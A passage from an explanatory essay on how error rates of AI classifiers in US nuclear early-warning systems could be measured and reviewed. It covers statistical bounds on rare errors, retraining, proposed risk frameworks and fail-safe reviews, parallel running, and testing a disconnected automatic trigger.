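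Retraining adds to the difficulty, because a clean record applies only to the version of the software that produced it. If engineers retrain a filter every year and the system sees five real launches a month, each version processes only 60 launches. By the 3/n bound, 60 launches without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of 5%. Engineers can also test each new version on old recordings kept out of its training, but the recordings become a less reliable test if engineers keep adjusting the classifier until it does well on them.

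STRATCOM may know its software's error rates well, but secrecy would keep them from a rival trying to judge the chance of a mistaken American launch. Governments have a reason to withhold even good results, because the details could help an attacker.

On balance, learned systems make common errors easier to know about, at least for the systems' operators. Mistaken retaliation depends mostly on rare errors, which are about as hard to know about as before, and perhaps harder where frequent retraining keeps changing which ones occur.

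### What the proposed checks could reveal

The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for a standard risk framework covering AI in American nuclear systems. The framework would require tests on data relevant to actual use, including secret data where necessary, and stricter oversight where a failure could lead to escalation. Testers would observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the system with various known methods to see how the software and its operators react.

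Such tests could show how often a language model invents details in an intelligence summary, or how much more often an exhausted crew accepts a false alarm. They would be less likely to find weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for. The proposal puts STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office in charge of applying the framework. Both have the necessary access and expertise, but STRATCOM would be judging systems it depends on.

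The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how a nuclear system could allow accidental or unauthorised use. It warns that these reviews can no longer assume that systems behave largely as designed or that testing can adequately validate them.

A review of this kind is better suited to finding faulty connections than to measuring error rates. Reviewers could find that two supposedly independent classifiers learned from the same labels, that an update had removed the operators' access to raw data, or that a supplier could change the software without a new test. American auditors found comparable problems in the 1980s, when command posts processed the same data differently. By tracing every message from sensor to commander, reviewers might also find that a step described as human approval gives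 the person nothing to check.

Parallel running means feeding live data to a new classifier while crews continue to act only on the old system. If the two disagreed on 1% of 6,500 tracks a month, analysts would have about two disagreements a day to investigate. Parallel running would reveal changes in the live data that an archive can't contain, such as the effects of a new satellite or an unusual season. It would not reveal errors that both systems make. It also would not show how crews react to the new classifier's verdicts, because crews wouldn't see them.

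Engineers could test an automatic trigger in the same way, by leaving it disconnected from any weapon and recording each time it would have fired. One false firing would be strong evidence against the system, but a period without any would be much weaker evidence in its favor. After ten years without a firing, the true rate of mistaken launches could still be as high as one every three or four years. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without a firing or any change to the software.
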